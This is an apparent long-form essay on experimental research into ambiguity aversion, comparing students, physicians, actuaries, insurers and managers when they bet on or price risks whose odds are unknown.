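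The earlier experiments all matched the lottery to a probability that the student had stated. The fifth avoided this by using the same principle as a belief hedge. Sixty-eight students priced 12 bets, each with a $15 prize, by naming the amount of cash that the bet was worth to them. Half of them priced a bet that the air distance between New York and San Francisco is more than 2,500 miles, and half priced a bet that it is less. Other bets were about the distance between Beijing and Bangkok. If the two halves held similar beliefs and priced bets at their expected value, their prices would average $7.50 on any topic.

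On average, the students valued bets on familiar topics at $7.12, nearly 20% more than the $5.96 they gave for unfamiliar ones. But they valued a coin toss for the same prize at $7, almost the same as a familiar bet. In this experiment, knowledge seems to have removed an aversion to unknown odds without creating a preference for them. The evidence that people prefer their own judgement to known odds comes from the experiments with stated probabilities, which are easier to challenge.

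### Credit, blame and comparison

Heath and Tversky's main explanation is that bets bring people credit or blame as well as financial gains or losses. A football expert can take credit for a correct prediction and call a wrong one an upset. Someone who knows nothing about football gets no credit for a lucky guess and looks ignorant after a bad one. In a lottery, winning and losing are both luck. People can therefore expect the best balance of credit to blame in their own field, the worst in an unfamiliar one, and something in between in a lottery.

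The same reasoning applies to Ellsberg's unknown urn, because the player could know its contents but does not. It also predicts that people will prefer betting on the future to betting on the past. Heath and Tversky offered 184 people a bet on whether a randomly selected share would rise or fall tomorrow, or on whether it had risen or fallen yesterday. The two bets are equally ambiguous to someone who hasn't seen yesterday's prices, but 67% chose tomorrow. Heath and Tversky also consider a simpler explanation, which is that people usually do better in areas they understand and may keep preferring those areas out of habit when the odds are no better.

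In *Ambiguity Aversion and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Fox, Goedde-Menke and Tannenbaum (2021) argue more narrowly that people dislike bets that depend on facts they don't know but someone could, and do not mind randomness. Suppose an urn holds three balls, each red or black in an unknown mix. A player can bet on the colour of a single draw or on the colour of the majority. If neither colour is more likely than the other, each bet has a 50% chance of winning. But the majority bet depends only on a fact about the urn, while the single draw also depends on luck, so a player who is wrong about the majority may still draw the right colour.

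In six experiments with urns and real events, Fox and colleagues found that ambiguity-averse people who knew little about a subject preferred bets that depended more on luck. This preference grew as people felt less knowledgeable, and led some to choose objectively inferior bets. Describing the same uncertainty as more random or more knowable also changed how attractive people found a bet.

Blame may not be needed to explain these preferences. *Information Gaps for Risk and Ambiguity* attributes them to attention. A bet makes people think about an unanswered question, which they may find unpleasant or enjoyable. On this view, a football fan might like betting on football because they enjoy thinking about it, even if nobody else will learn of the bet.

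How ignorant people feel can also depend on what they have just compared. In *Ambiguity Aversion and Comparative Ignorance*, Fox and Tversky (1995) argue that ambiguity aversion arises when people compare a bet with a less ambiguous one, or themselves with better-informed people. In their experiments, aversion appeared when people valued both a clear and a vague bet, but seemed to vanish when they saw only one. Fox and colleagues cite a 2002 follow-up by Fox and Martin Weber as further evidence that contrasts in knowledge drive the aversion. They also describe an experiment about betting on which of two apples held more seeds. People would pay more to bet before anyone had cut the apples open than after someone else had counted the seeds.

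Later experiments support a weaker version of the claim. *Comparative Ignorance and the Ellsberg Paradox* (2001) found that people still paid less for bets with unknown odds when they saw the bets separately, but the price difference was smaller than when they saw them together. Similarly, students in the thirty-country experiment were averse to ambiguity even without a side-by-side comparison. *Ambiguity in Individual Choice and Market Environments* also found evidence of the comparison effect in market outcomes.

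A physician choosing between an established drug and a new one can see that one option is less familiar than the other. A founder considering a single venture may not have such a comparison in mind, and so might show less ambiguity aversion even if the two have similar temperaments.

### A separate attitude for each source

If a person's attitude to ambiguity depends on the subject of the bet, a single number cannot describe it. In *The Rich Domain of Uncertainty*, Abdellaoui, Baillon and colleagues (2010) measured a separate attitude for each source of uncertainty, meaning a group of events produced by the same mechanism. The 62 students in their study considered bets on the temperature in Paris, the temperature in a randomly drawn remote country and the change in the French share index, all on one day about three months later.

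The researchers first measured beliefs. For Paris, they looked for the temperature at which a student was equally willing to bet on "warmer" and "colder". Both bets concern the same source, so any like or dislike of that source affects them equally. The student must therefore think each has a 50% chance. The researchers then split each half in the same way to get events that the student thought had a 25% chance, and so on.

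They then found the sure amount that each student considered as good as a €1,000 bet on these events. After allowing for how the student valued money, this gave the weight W(E) of each event, and a curve for each source S:

W(E) = w_S(P(E))

Here P(E) is the believed probability and w_S is the source function, which converts beliefs into willingness to bet. Source preference means that one source's curve lies above another's, so the person would rather bet on that source even when they believe the chances are the same. Abdellaoui and colleagues show that such differences can explain why investors prefer domestic shares.

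Half the students faced a real chance of payment, with one of them playing out one choice. The lines that best fit their averages were:

| Source | Insensitivity (a) | Pessimism (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Known odds | 0.30 | −0.11 |
| Paris temperature | 0.39 | −0.01 |
| French share index | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Foreign temperature | 0.29 | 0.06 |

These indices describe the weights rather than matching probabilities, so they include attitudes to risk. Ambiguity aversion, measured as the difference from known odds, was 0.10 for Paris temperature, 0.16 for the share index and 0.17 for foreign temperature.

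The order fits a preference for familiar sources, but most of the differences among the three natural sources were not statistically significant. The clearest difference was between Paris and foreign temperature for unlikely events. For one student, b was 0.12 for Paris and 0.55 for the foreign country. Although familiarity shifted attitudes, students who were pessimistic at known odds also tended to be pessimistic about every other source, with correlations of about 0.8.

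### Physicians betting on a new disease

Students who follow football are only loosely experts. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are physicians rational under ambiguity?*, tested whether trained professionals treat their own field differently. In April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, they recruited 127 American physicians and 130 other Americans through an online survey company, which checked the physicians' identities with their employers.

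Participants bet on one-day percentage changes in new US COVID-19 cases and in the Dow Jones share index. For cases, the three events were a fall of more than 5%, a rise of more than 10% and anything in between. For shares, the cut-offs were a fall of 3.5% and a rise of 3%. Gao and colleagues used these events as belief hedges to measure both ambiguity indices. The prize was $10. A public random-number service determined which answer counted, so that participants could check the draw.

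The regression without background controls implies these averages:

| Group and source | Ambiguity aversion (b) | Insensitivity (a) |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians, COVID-19 | 0.17 | 0.79 |
| Physicians, shares | 0.17 | 0.81 |
| Others, COVID-19 | 0.13 | 0.86 |
| Others, shares | 0.13 | 1.05 |

Physicians were modestly ambiguity averse and did not differ significantly from other people. They were no less averse to ambiguity about COVID-19 than about shares, whereas they should have been less averse about COVID-19 if medical training had produced a competence effect.

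The physicians' insensitivity was severe. Someone with their average indices for COVID-19 would treat a believed 10% chance like a known 33%, and a believed 90% chance like a known 50%. Physicians were significantly less insensitive than other people about shares but not about COVID-19, and Gao and colleagues conclude that the physicians' advantage may shrink in a new health crisis. The evidence for this is thin, because the gap between physicians and other people did not differ significantly between shares and COVID-19, even at the 10% level. The physicians' insensitivity hardly varied between the two sources, while the other participants were less insensitive about COVID-19 than about shares, which Gao and colleagues suggest may be due to news coverage.

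Some of the insensitivity may be inattention, because a participant who gave 50% for every event would have a = 1 and b = 0. Recruiting a physician cost more than $100, compared with about $6 for each of the other participants, so the two groups may not have taken equal care. Medical training is also hard to separate from education in general. Participants with graduate degrees were much less ambiguity averse than those without a bachelor's degree, and 83% of the physicians held doctorates, compared with 6% of the others.

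The larger problem is that this may not have been the physicians' own field. Gao and colleagues would have preferred epidemiologists and specialists in infectious diseases, but could not recruit enough of them during the outbreak. Daily case counts also depend on testing and reporting, about which a surgeon may know little. In April 2020 physicians might even have felt less competent than other people, because they were more aware of what nobody yet knew. The experiment is good evidence that medical expertise doesn't automatically make people comfortable with unknown odds in a new health crisis, but much weaker evidence about, for example, a cardiologist's attitude to unknown odds in heart disease.

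### Source preference or overconfidence?

A person who bets heavily on their own judgement may like betting in that area, or may overrate their chances. Heath and Tversky's experiments with stated probabilities do not fully separate these explanations. If a student privately believes an answer has an 85% chance of being right but writes down 75%, they would rather bet on the answer than on a lottery with a 75% chance of winning, even if they have no particular liking for betting in that area.

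Heath and Tversky replied that such understatement would make students look less overconfident in areas they knew well, but the students looked more overconfident there. This does not settle the matter, because a student who is 85% confident but writes 75% still looks overconfident if right only 60% of the time. Heath and Tversky also noted that they had paid students for accurate estimates in the experiment with strong and weak areas, but attitudes to risk can distort answers under such payment schemes too. Their best reply is the fifth experiment, which used no stated probabilities. It found that people preferred betting on familiar topics to betting on unfamiliar ones, but found little sign that they preferred familiar topics to known odds.

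The same difficulty affects experiments in which researchers supply the probability, a method that Robin Hogarth and Howard Kunreuther used to study insurance. Heath and Tversky asked people to imagine that they were insuring a business and had estimated the chance of a loss at 1%. Of those told to feel confident in the estimate, 45% expected to revise it upwards, compared with 75% of those told to feel considerable uncertainty about it. When the estimate was 90%, uncertainty made people expect to revise it downwards. Apparent attitudes to ambiguity in such scenarios, including those given to actuaries, may therefore partly reflect changes in belief.

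*Unpacking Overconfident Behavior* (2022) separates belief from attitude. For a bet on one's own performance, let m be the matching probability, P the believed chance and T the true chance. Then:

m − T = (P − T) + (m − P)

The first bracket is overconfidence and the second is the ambiguity attitude. To measure both, the researchers gave 58 students a reasoning test and had them bet on their scores. They inferred the students' beliefs by splitting the range of scores into halves that the students found equally attractive to bet on, as Abdellaoui and colleagues had done with temperatures. They then measured matching probabilities.

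The students scored 55% on average, but their beliefs implied an expected score of only 50%, so they were underconfident. They also liked betting on themselves. When they believed they had a 50% chance of reaching a certain score, their matching probability averaged 69%. This preference offset their underconfidence, so their matching probabilities implied an expected score of 55%. Anyone who took those probabilities for beliefs would have concluded that the students judged themselves accurately.

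A second experiment, with 289 people in the main analysis, used either easy or hard questions:

| Questions | Average score | Expected score | Ambiguity index b for bets on score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 84% | 72% | −0.21 |
| Hard | 21% | 42% | −0.09 |

People who answered easy questions underestimated their scores but were more ambiguity seeking, so overconfidence cannot explain their willingness to bet. People who answered hard questions were overconfident and somewhat ambiguity seeking. When betting on an urn with an even chance of winning, 61% of all participants were ambiguity averse. Across bets on score and on rank, the effect of the ambiguity attitude was typically a fifth to a third as large as the error in beliefs, so overconfidence, where it occurs, is usually the bigger influence.

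Felt competence mattered in this experiment, but not consistently. People who rated themselves highly were more ambiguity seeking when betting on their rank. For bets on scores, there was only weak evidence of this, and only with hard questions. The bets concerned a test that people had already taken, so their attitude to a future event that partly depends on chance, such as a product launch, may be different.

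A third possibility is that people like to bet on themselves doing well. Benoit, Dubra and Romagnoli, in *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters*, found that a desire for control made bets on doing well more attractive and bets on doing badly less so. The matching probabilities in *Unpacking Overconfident Behavior* all came from bets on reaching at least a certain score or rank, so this desire could explain part of the measured ambiguity seeking. It may also have played a part in Heath and Tversky's first experiment, where students chose a bet against their own answer over the matched lottery only 40.5% of the time, however confident they had been.

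Personal control does not fully explain people's readiness to bet on what they know. Klein, Cerully, Monin and Moore (2010) separated competence from control and from the origin of the ambiguity, and found that competence and ambiguity aversion had independent effects. Participants even preferred known odds to a bet on their own ability when the ambiguity came from chance rather than from doubt about that ability.

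Bets on both success and failure would help tell these explanations apart. Overconfidence raises the matching probability for success and lowers the one for failure, whereas a liking for the source raises both. A desire to do well has the same effect as overconfidence, but the effect should disappear when people bet on someone else's performance.

A full test on professionals would also need to measure how competent they feel and how accurate they are. Gao and colleagues' method removes the influence of beliefs, but it does not show whether the physicians felt, or were, competent to predict the pandemic.

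## Do people who price risk for a living treat unknown odds differently?

Unlike most physicians, actuaries calculate probabilities all day. They estimate the chance of a loss and recommend a price for insuring it, and underwriters then decide whether to offer cover and on what terms. If people avoid unknown odds because they are bad at probability, actuaries should avoid such odds less than almost anyone.

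### Is ambiguity aversion a mistake?

Much of the case that treating unknown odds differently is a mistake concerns compound risk, a lottery over lotteries in which every probability is known. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a player draws a card from a deck that is 25% red or from one that is 75% red. The chance of red is ½ × 25% + ½ × 75% = 50%, the same as in an evenly mixed deck. Economists call this calculation reducing the compound risk. Someone who reduces the risk this way will pay as much for the two-stage bet as for a simple 50% chance.

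A player may think of Ellsberg's unknown urn as a compound lottery over all the mixes it could contain. If each mix is as likely as its mirror image, the chance of winning is 50% and there is no reason to avoid the bet. Halevy (2007), in *Ellsberg Revisited*, found that attitudes to ambiguity and to compound lotteries were tightly associated. Subjects who reduced compound lotteries to a single probability tended to be neutral towards ambiguity, while those who did not tended to be averse or seeking. Halevy concluded that failure to reduce compound lotteries underlies the Ellsberg paradox. If that failure is an arithmetic error, mathematical training should eliminate ambiguity aversion, and a company's board should correct for it rather than respect it.

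Other researchers later found the link in more groups of students and in a representative American sample. But Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido (2015), in *Experiments on Compound Risk in Relation to Simple Risk and to Ambiguity*, found a much weaker link. Most of their ambiguity-neutral subjects failed to reduce compound risk, and almost a quarter of the subjects who reduced it were not neutral towards ambiguity. Everyone in that last group came from the more quantitatively sophisticated part of the subject pool.

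Even a strong correlation would not show which attitude causes the other. Someone who cannot work out a two-stage bet may see it as a bet with unknown odds and dislike it for that reason. Testing people who can do the arithmetic would show whether this is the reason.

### Actuaries and students bet on the same cards

For *Unraveling Ambiguity Aversion*, Aydogan, Berger and Bosetti recruited 84 actuaries at the 2018 International Congress of Actuaries in Berlin. The actuaries were on average about 40 years old with 13 years of experience, and 90% had at least a master's degree. The comparison group was 125 social science students at Bocconi University in Milan.

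Everyone chose which colour of card to bet on. The prize was €20 for students and €200 for actuaries, who earn far more. The researchers paid every student, but only one actuary in ten, for one choice. For each bet, they found the sure amount that a person considered equally good, and compared it with the amount for a deck known to be half red and half black. The premium is the difference between the two amounts as a share of the larger one.

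| Deck | Premium, actuaries | Premium, students |
|---|---|---|
| All red or all black, each with a known 50% chance | −0.7% | 1.0% |
| 25% red or 75% red, each with a known 50% chance | 2.3% | 13.6% |
| All red or all black, chances unknown | 12.1% | 13.0% |
| 25% red or 75% red, chances unknown | 10.6% | 18.1% |
| Any mix of red and black (Ellsberg) | 19.0% | 19.1% |

The second row shows the effect of training. Students disliked the harder compound risk almost as much as some of the ambiguous bets, while the actuaries' 2.3% was not significantly different from zero after correcting for multiple tests. Training made no difference to the average in the last row.

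The first and third rows give the cleanest comparison. In both, the deck is a single colour, so there is almost nothing to calculate, and the only difference is whether the chance of each colour is stated. Actuaries valued the bet about 12% less when it wasn't.

Attitudes to compound risk and to unknown odds were also unrelated among actuaries. The correlation between the premium for the harder compound risk and the Ellsberg premium was 0.48 for students and 0.11 for actuaries. After a correction for measurement error that combined the easier and harder versions, the correlation was 0.92 for students and 0.06 for actuaries. Bosetti concludes in *Risk Experts Are Just As Afraid of the Unknown As Everyone Else* that the reaction to unknown odds resembles a preference and is not just a computational problem.

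That title holds for the averages but not for the typical actuary. Aydogan and colleagues counted people as neutral only if they valued all three ambiguous bets exactly as much as the known deck. Their counts imply that 35 of the 74 actuaries who answered consistently throughout were not neutral, compared with 96 of about 112 students. For the actuaries' average to match the students', those 35 must have had an average Ellsberg premium of about 40%, against about 22% for the 96 students. Training or selection may therefore have removed ambiguity aversion in some actuaries, while others were strongly averse.

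The samples were also too small to rule out a moderate difference. Going by the standard errors, the actuaries' true average could be about 8 percentage points above or below the students'. The groups differed in age, income and field of study as well as skill with probabilities, although work experience made no difference among the actuaries.

Supporters of Halevy's view can point out that 20 of the 21 actuaries who failed to reduce compound risk were not neutral towards ambiguity either. Failing to reduce is still a good sign that someone will react to unknown odds. But 15 actuaries reduced every compound risk and reacted to unknown odds anyway, so the failure cannot be the whole cause. (Most of the students and policymakers in *Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016) could also reduce compound risks if these were simple enough.)

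All the bets offered an even chance of a gain, the case in which students most reliably avoid ambiguity. The experiment doesn't show how actuaries would treat an unlikely gain or a likely loss, or whether people who work with small probabilities are more sensitive to differences in likelihood than others.

### Turning down a bet that is never worse

If ambiguity aversion is a preference, it can be a costly one. Jabarian and Lazarus (2022), in *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox*, tested this with a bet in which a player draws a ball, puts it back, draws again, and wins if the colours match. If the share of red balls is r, the chance of winning is

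r² + (1 − r)² = ½ + 2(r − ½)²

The chance that two balls drawn with replacement match in color is 50% if the urn holds an even mix of two colors, and higher for any other mix. If one third of the balls are red, it is 5/9. When the mix is unknown, someone who applies the maxmin rule to the possible mixes would be indifferent between betting on a match and taking a known 50% chance, because the worst case is 50%.

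The 708 American participants stated the sure amount each bet for a $3 prize was worth to them. On average, they valued a single draw from a known 50–50 urn at $1.18 and two draws from the unknown urn at $1.01. Of the participants, 55% valued the known urn more highly.

To check whether participants understood the bet, the researchers gave 179 participants partial information about the urn. These participants valued the two-ball bet at $0.99 when the urn held 40 to 60 red balls out of 100, at $1.32 when it held 60 to 100, and at $2.08 when it held 95 to 100. They evidently saw that a lopsided urn is better, but they were just as reluctant as other participants to bet on the fully unknown urn.

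Jabarian and Lazarus go a little too far in inferring that people avoid ambiguity for its own sake and not because it might lead to a worse outcome. A person can see that 95 red balls make a match likely without realising that no mix makes a match less than 50% likely. Some participants may also have believed that the urn's contents changed between draws, which would remove the unknown urn's advantage. The researchers could not rule this out, because participants valued two draws from one unknown urn about as much as one draw from each of two separate unknown urns.

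The experiment also provides some of the best evidence for Halevy's side. After a correction for measurement error, the preference for the known urn over the two-ball bet correlated at 0.95 with aversion to compound risk. The two attitudes are therefore almost perfectly correlated in the general population but hardly correlated among actuaries. Both findings can be true if complicated bets feel ambiguous to people who cannot simplify them. An actuary who can do the algebra above might well take the two-ball bet and still avoid Ellsberg's urn.

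Chew, Ratchford and Sagi (2018), in *You Need to Recognise Ambiguity to Avoid It*, presented Ellsberg's two urns as complicated but essentially equivalent tables. Subjects who understood the tables were about as ambiguity averse as people usually are, while those who understood them poorly seemed to choose at random. This suggests that confusion doesn't cause ambiguity aversion, because if it did, the most confused subjects should have been the most averse.

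Before the main task, the researchers asked about draws from a deck of cards of unknown composition. They classed subjects who gave probabilities for the draws as "probability-minded" and those who did not as "ambiguity-minded", and this helped to explain the choices of subjects who understood the task. Ratchford argues that whether a choice is a mistake depends on how the person interpreted the task. Someone who sees a 50% chance in the unknown urn and pays to avoid it is inconsistent, but someone who sees no probability there is not making an arithmetical error. Critics would reply that either person could get a 50% chance by tossing a coin to choose which colour to bet on, as Raiffa suggested.

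People may also avoid ambiguous bets because they are applying a sensible rule where it doesn't apply. Chen (2024), in *Is ambiguity aversion a preference?*, notes that it is often wise not to bet against someone who knows more, and that in most experiments the experimenter knows, or could know, what is in the urn. When other subjects filled the urn, removing that advantage, participants preferred the ambiguous bet. But Chen also describes an experiment in which balls fell at random through a board of nails into the bags, and most subjects were still ambiguity averse, at about the usual rate. An insurer has better reason than a student to suspect that the other party knows more, because the owner of a fuel tank may know that it is leaking.

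### What insurers charge when the odds are unknown

Insurance mostly concerns unlikely losses, for which the fourfold pattern also predicts ambiguity aversion. The main evidence comes from surveys in which professionals priced imaginary risks. They faced no financial consequences, but the task was close to their everyday work.

For *Pricing Insurance and Warranties*, Hogarth and Kunreuther (1992) wrote to 1,165 members of the Casualty Actuarial Society in North America, and 463 of them priced a warranty for a computer maker. The warranty covered a component that might fail within a year, at a cost of $100 per computer. Experts agreed on the probability of failure in the known version, but in the ambiguous version they disagreed, and the actuary had the same figure as a "best estimate" with no confidence in it. Failures were either independent across computers or perfectly correlated, so that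 all the computers failed or none did.

Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993), in *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*, give the median answers for a sale of 100,000 computers. These correspond to roughly the following prices per computer:

| Chance of failure | Expected cost | Independent, known | Independent, ambiguous | Correlated, known | Correlated, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.10 | $0.11 | $0.50 | $0.10 | $1.00 |
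| 1% | $1.00 | $1.05 | $2.00 | $1.22 | $11.11 |
| 10% | $10.00 | $10.00 | $12.50 | $12.50 | $25.00 |

Each median comes from only 14 to 22 actuaries, but the full sample shows the same effects. With independent failures, the expected cost averaged 85% of the price when the probability was known and 56% when it was ambiguous. With correlated failures, the averages were 60% and 36%. Another six actuaries, all given ambiguous versions, refused to insure at any price.

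The proportional surcharge in the table shrinks as failure becomes more likely. Ambiguity multiplied the price by at least 4.5 at a 0.1% chance of failure, but by no more than 2 at a 10% chance. Insensitivity would produce this pattern. In earlier experiments by Hogarth and Kunreuther, ambiguity aversion also declined as losses became more likely, and participants acting as consumers preferred ambiguity when a loss was very likely.

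Underwriters gave similar answers. Kunreuther and colleagues asked them to price a 1% chance of a $1 million loss, which has an expected cost of $10,000. In some versions, the size of the loss was uncertain too, with a best estimate of $1 million. The average answers imply these premiums:

| Risk | Both known | Probability ambiguous | Size of loss uncertain | Both unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed peril | $15,900 | $24,400 | $17,900 | $27,000 |
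| Earthquake damage to a factory | $19,600 | $23,300 | $23,800 | $29,400 |
| Leak from an underground storage tank | $17,500 | $27,000 | $24,400 | $32,300 |

Ambiguity about the probability raised premiums by 54% for the unnamed peril and for storage tanks, but by only 19% for earthquakes. Underwriters may have had their own doubts about the earthquake scenario and not fully accepted the "known" 1% probability. Their premiums were well above the expected cost even when nothing was ambiguous, although the researchers had told them to leave out expenses and profit.

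In a third survey, reinsurers, who insure other insurers, gave answers that implied premiums 26% to 69% higher when the risk was ambiguous. Only 9% of the reinsurers replied, compared with 19% of the underwriters and 40% of the actuaries. People who find unknown odds especially troubling may have been more likely to reply.

Of the 70 actuaries whose notes on the questionnaire explained their prices, 20 charged the expected loss, 15 multiplied it by a safety factor and 5 added an amount based on the variance. The other 30 calculated the expected loss but charged more without saying why. One actuary priced an ambiguous 1% chance of losing $100,000 by multiplying the expected loss of $1,000 by 100/70 and rounding up to $1,450. For an ambiguous 65% chance, the same actuary multiplied by 100/80, a surcharge of 25% instead of 43%. Another added 25% to the price of a 35% chance because it was ambiguous,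 and nothing when it was known.

These factors appear to be a matter of judgement. The actuarial literature recommended a loading for ambiguity but gave no method for setting it, and Dietz and Niehoerster (2019) still describe the industry as relying on simple rules of thumb.

### Experts who disagree and experts who are unsure

Ambiguity can mean that experts agree on a range or that they each give a different precise figure. Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, asked 80 American insurers, about two thirds of them actuaries, to price one year of cover against a $100,000 loss to a home. The insurers had estimates from two firms that model disasters. In one case both firms put the annual chance at 1%, in another both gave a range of 0.5% to 2%, and in the third, one firm said 0.5% and the other 2%.

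| Hazard | Both say 1% | Both say 0.5% to 2% | One says 0.5%, the other 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | $1,137 | $1,614 | $1,479 |
| Flood | $1,342 | $1,620 | $1,758 |
| Hurricane | $1,369 | $1,549 | $1,765 |
| All | $1,281 | $1,596 | $1,668 |

Insurers charged 25% more when the firms agreed on a range of probabilities than when the probability was known, and 30% more when the firms disagreed. These figures compare geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high prices.

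However, the surcharge may largely result from the study's design. The researchers chose 1% for the known case because it is the geometric mean of 0.5% and 2%. An insurer who takes the ordinary average gets 1.25%, which raises the expected loss from $1,000 to $1,250 and alone justifies a 25% higher premium. Cabantous and colleagues noticed the problem and repeated the analysis with the ordinary average, but they put the expected loss at $1,125, which is too low.

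With the correct figure, the mean premium is above the expected loss by 28% for known odds, 28% for a range and 33% for conflicting estimates. These means show little sign of ambiguity aversion, but the medians show more. The median insurer charged exactly the expected loss when the odds were known, but 20% above $1,250 for a range and 54% above it when the firms disagreed. The survey therefore provides weaker evidence than the surveys by Hogarth, Kunreuther and their colleagues, which used the same best estimate in the ambiguous and known versions.

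The study also does not show whether disagreement is worse than imprecision. The overall difference between $1,596 and $1,668 was not statistically significant. Insurers charged more for disagreement about floods and hurricanes, but these differences were not significant. For fires, they charged significantly less for disagreement. An earlier survey of French actuaries found higher prices when experts disagreed.

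The researchers expected disagreement to raise prices by making the experts look incompetent. For fires, all the insurers considered both firms competent when the firms agreed on 1%, but only 60% did when the firms disagreed. Yet fire was the hazard for which disagreement lowered the price. One possible reason is that insurers have plenty of data on house fires and dismissed the higher estimate as mistaken. For hurricanes, 52% found it unusual for the two firms to agree on a precise figure, but only 32% found it unusual for them to agree on a range. So insurers don't always take precision as a sign of knowledge, and whether they do seems to depend on how much anyone could know about the hazard.

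### An attitude or a business rule?

An insurer can have good reason to charge more for unknown odds even if it doesn't dislike ambiguity. Suppose it sells 100,000 warranties that pay $100 each, failures are independent, and everyone agrees the chance of each failure is 1%. The insurer can expect about 1,000 claims, give or take 60. Now suppose two equally credible experts put the chance at 0.5% and 1.5%. The average is still 1%, but the insurer can expect about 500 claims if the first expert is right and about 1,500 if the second is. Selling more warranties does not reduce this uncertainty, because an error in the estimate affects all of them.

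Actuaries often set prices to keep the chance of ruin below some limit. If this insurer has no reserves and wants premiums to cover claims with 99% probability, it must charge about $1.07 per warranty in the first case and $1.58 in the second. The second price is 47% higher, even though the insurer simply averages the two experts' estimates and applies the same limit in both cases. Ordinary caution about ruin may therefore explain much of the actuaries' median prices for independent failures, $1.05 and $2.00.

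This explanation fails when the losses are perfectly correlated. If all the computers fail together, the insurer is making a single bet of $10 million, and two equally credible estimates of 0.5% and 1.5% amount to a 1% chance of losing it. An insurer that maximises expected utility would charge the same as for a known 1%, however risk averse it is. The actuaries' median price instead rose from $1.22 to $11.11. This is the best evidence in the surveys that professionals react to ambiguity itself.

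A limit on ruin could still produce that jump if a company applies it to the highest estimate of the risk instead of the average. A company that tolerates a 1.2% chance of ruin would accept a known 1% risk but reject one that a single expert puts at 1.5%. This policy would make the company ambiguity averse even if its actuaries were not. One actuary who priced a correlated, ambiguous risk for Hogarth and Kunreuther would have either refused the business or asked for a premium close to the full loss, and mentioned the risk of ruin and the reaction of directors, shareholders and regulators. Other actuaries complained that the questionnaire did not say how much the company could afford to lose.

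Another possible explanation is that actuaries with no confidence in the "best estimate" based their prices on a higher probability. Heath and Tversky found that people who feel unsure of a 1% estimate often expect to revise it upwards. But the revision would have to be very large to explain the correlated case, since a price of $11.11 covers the expected cost of an 11% chance of failure.

Competition gives insurers a reason to distrust their own estimates. The company with the lowest estimate will usually quote the lowest price and win the customer, so winning suggests that the estimate was too low. The more the estimates vary, the more an insurer should add to its price to protect itself from this "winner's curse". In interviews with Kunreuther and colleagues, reinsurers distinguished between kinds of ambiguity. They would usually cover an unfamiliar risk, or one on which experts disagreed,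 though perhaps at a higher price. They tended to decline at any price if they suspected that they were missing an important fact or doubted the quality of the information. Declining protects them from customers who know more than they do, the concern that Chen sees behind the urn experiments.

Actuaries and underwriters both have to justify their prices inside the firm, so each may add a margin for ambiguity, and these margins can compound. If an actuary adds 50% for ambiguity and an underwriter who doesn't know this adds another 50%, the customer pays 2.25 times the original price, although neither is that averse to ambiguity. Kunreuther and colleagues suggest that actuaries disclose their adjustments to prevent this.

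Actual market prices would be better evidence than questionnaires, but Hogarth and Kunreuther point out that it is hard to find transactions that are identical except for ambiguity. They describe a real case from 1986, in which a television manufacturer promised to refund customers in Belgium for their sets if the country won the football World Cup. The manufacturer insured itself against the potential $300,000 loss for about $30,000, although bookmakers' odds of 25 to 1 implied an expected loss of less than $12,000. The premium also had to cover the insurer's expenses and profit, so only part of the difference could have been a charge for unknown odds.

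## Are managers and entrepreneurs more willing to act on unknown odds?

An insurer that dislikes the odds can raise its price or decline the business. A hotel owner on a stormy coast has to accept the chance of damage, and a founder with an untested product cannot look up how often such products succeed. People who dislike unknown odds might therefore be expected to avoid running a business. *Entrepreneurs Under Uncertainty* (Holm, Opper and Nee, 2013) points out that Frank Knight thought entrepreneurs might judge uncertain situations better than others, but he did not claim that they disliked uncertainty less.

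### Storm damage in North Carolina

Two economists surveyed business owners and managers on the coast of North Carolina, where storms are a familiar threat. They approached 373 businesses and 266 replied, a much higher response rate than in the surveys of actuaries and underwriters.

In one question, respondents chose between two sites. At the first, two experts both put the chance of storm damage at 30%. At the second, one expert said 20% and the other said 40%. Of 130 respondents, 73 (56%) preferred the second site. Ellsberg's urns would suggest that most people avoid the ambiguous site, but this result doesn't show a clear preference for ambiguity either, because 130 people choosing by coin toss would split at least this unevenly about one time in five.

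The researchers argued in 1999 that ambiguity produces both fear and hope, and that hope comes to outweigh fear as a loss becomes more likely. If one expert puts the chance of damage at 1% and another at 19%, an owner worries about the 19%. If the estimates are 81% and 99%, the owner takes comfort from the 81%. Owners therefore tend to prefer agreement between experts when damage is unlikely and disagreement when it is likely, which is the fourfold pattern for losses.

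This may partly explain why insurers look more cautious than their customers. Insurers mostly price losses that have a few per cent chance of happening, where fear dominates. An owner facing a much more likely loss could have the same attitude as an insurer and still welcome the same disagreement between experts. The choice of site could also reflect beliefs, because an owner who simply found the 20% estimate more credible would choose the second site too.

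Many respondents also disliked uncertainty about when an outcome would occur. They tended to be the ones averse to ambiguous probabilities of storm damage, so the two dislikes may have a common source.

### When the size of the outcome is unclear

Managers are often unsure how likely a project is to succeed and how much it will earn or cost. Ho, Keller and Keltyka (2002), in *Effects of Outcome and Probabilistic Ambiguity on Managerial Choices*, studied both kinds of uncertainty with 79 MBA students, who compared options against a single-figure benchmark. In a task where only the size of the outcome was vague, most participants preferred the vague option for losses and the precise one for gains.

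When the probabilities were ambiguous, the same switch appeared only if participants saw little difference in riskiness between the two options in the loss condition. Ambiguity may therefore matter most in close decisions. In their written reasons, participants often called the option with a vague outcome risky, even when the problem presented it as certain, so some of their apparent attitude to ambiguity may be an attitude to perceived risk.

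*Managers' variance investigation decisions* (Ho and colleagues, 2001) asked 79 MBA students which department's expenses they would investigate. Spending below the firm's normal range was supposed to be as bad as spending above it. When the amounts were vague, participants consistently investigated the department with the vague figures. When the probabilities were vague, most participants either always chose the ambiguous department or always chose the clear one.

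A manager who dislikes unknown odds has good reason to investigate the ambiguous department, because doing so can reveal the odds. Choosing it here is therefore not ambiguity seeking in the usual sense. Subjects in urn experiments cannot investigate, so their choices may be a poor guide to what managers do when they can find out more before they commit.

### Entrepreneurs and Ellsberg's urns

Early research on entrepreneurs relied on questionnaires about how comfortable people felt in ambiguous situations. Åstebro and colleagues describe mixed results. A 1985 study found that entrepreneurship students were more tolerant of ambiguity than other students, but several later studies found no relation between tolerance and becoming, or wanting to become, an entrepreneur.

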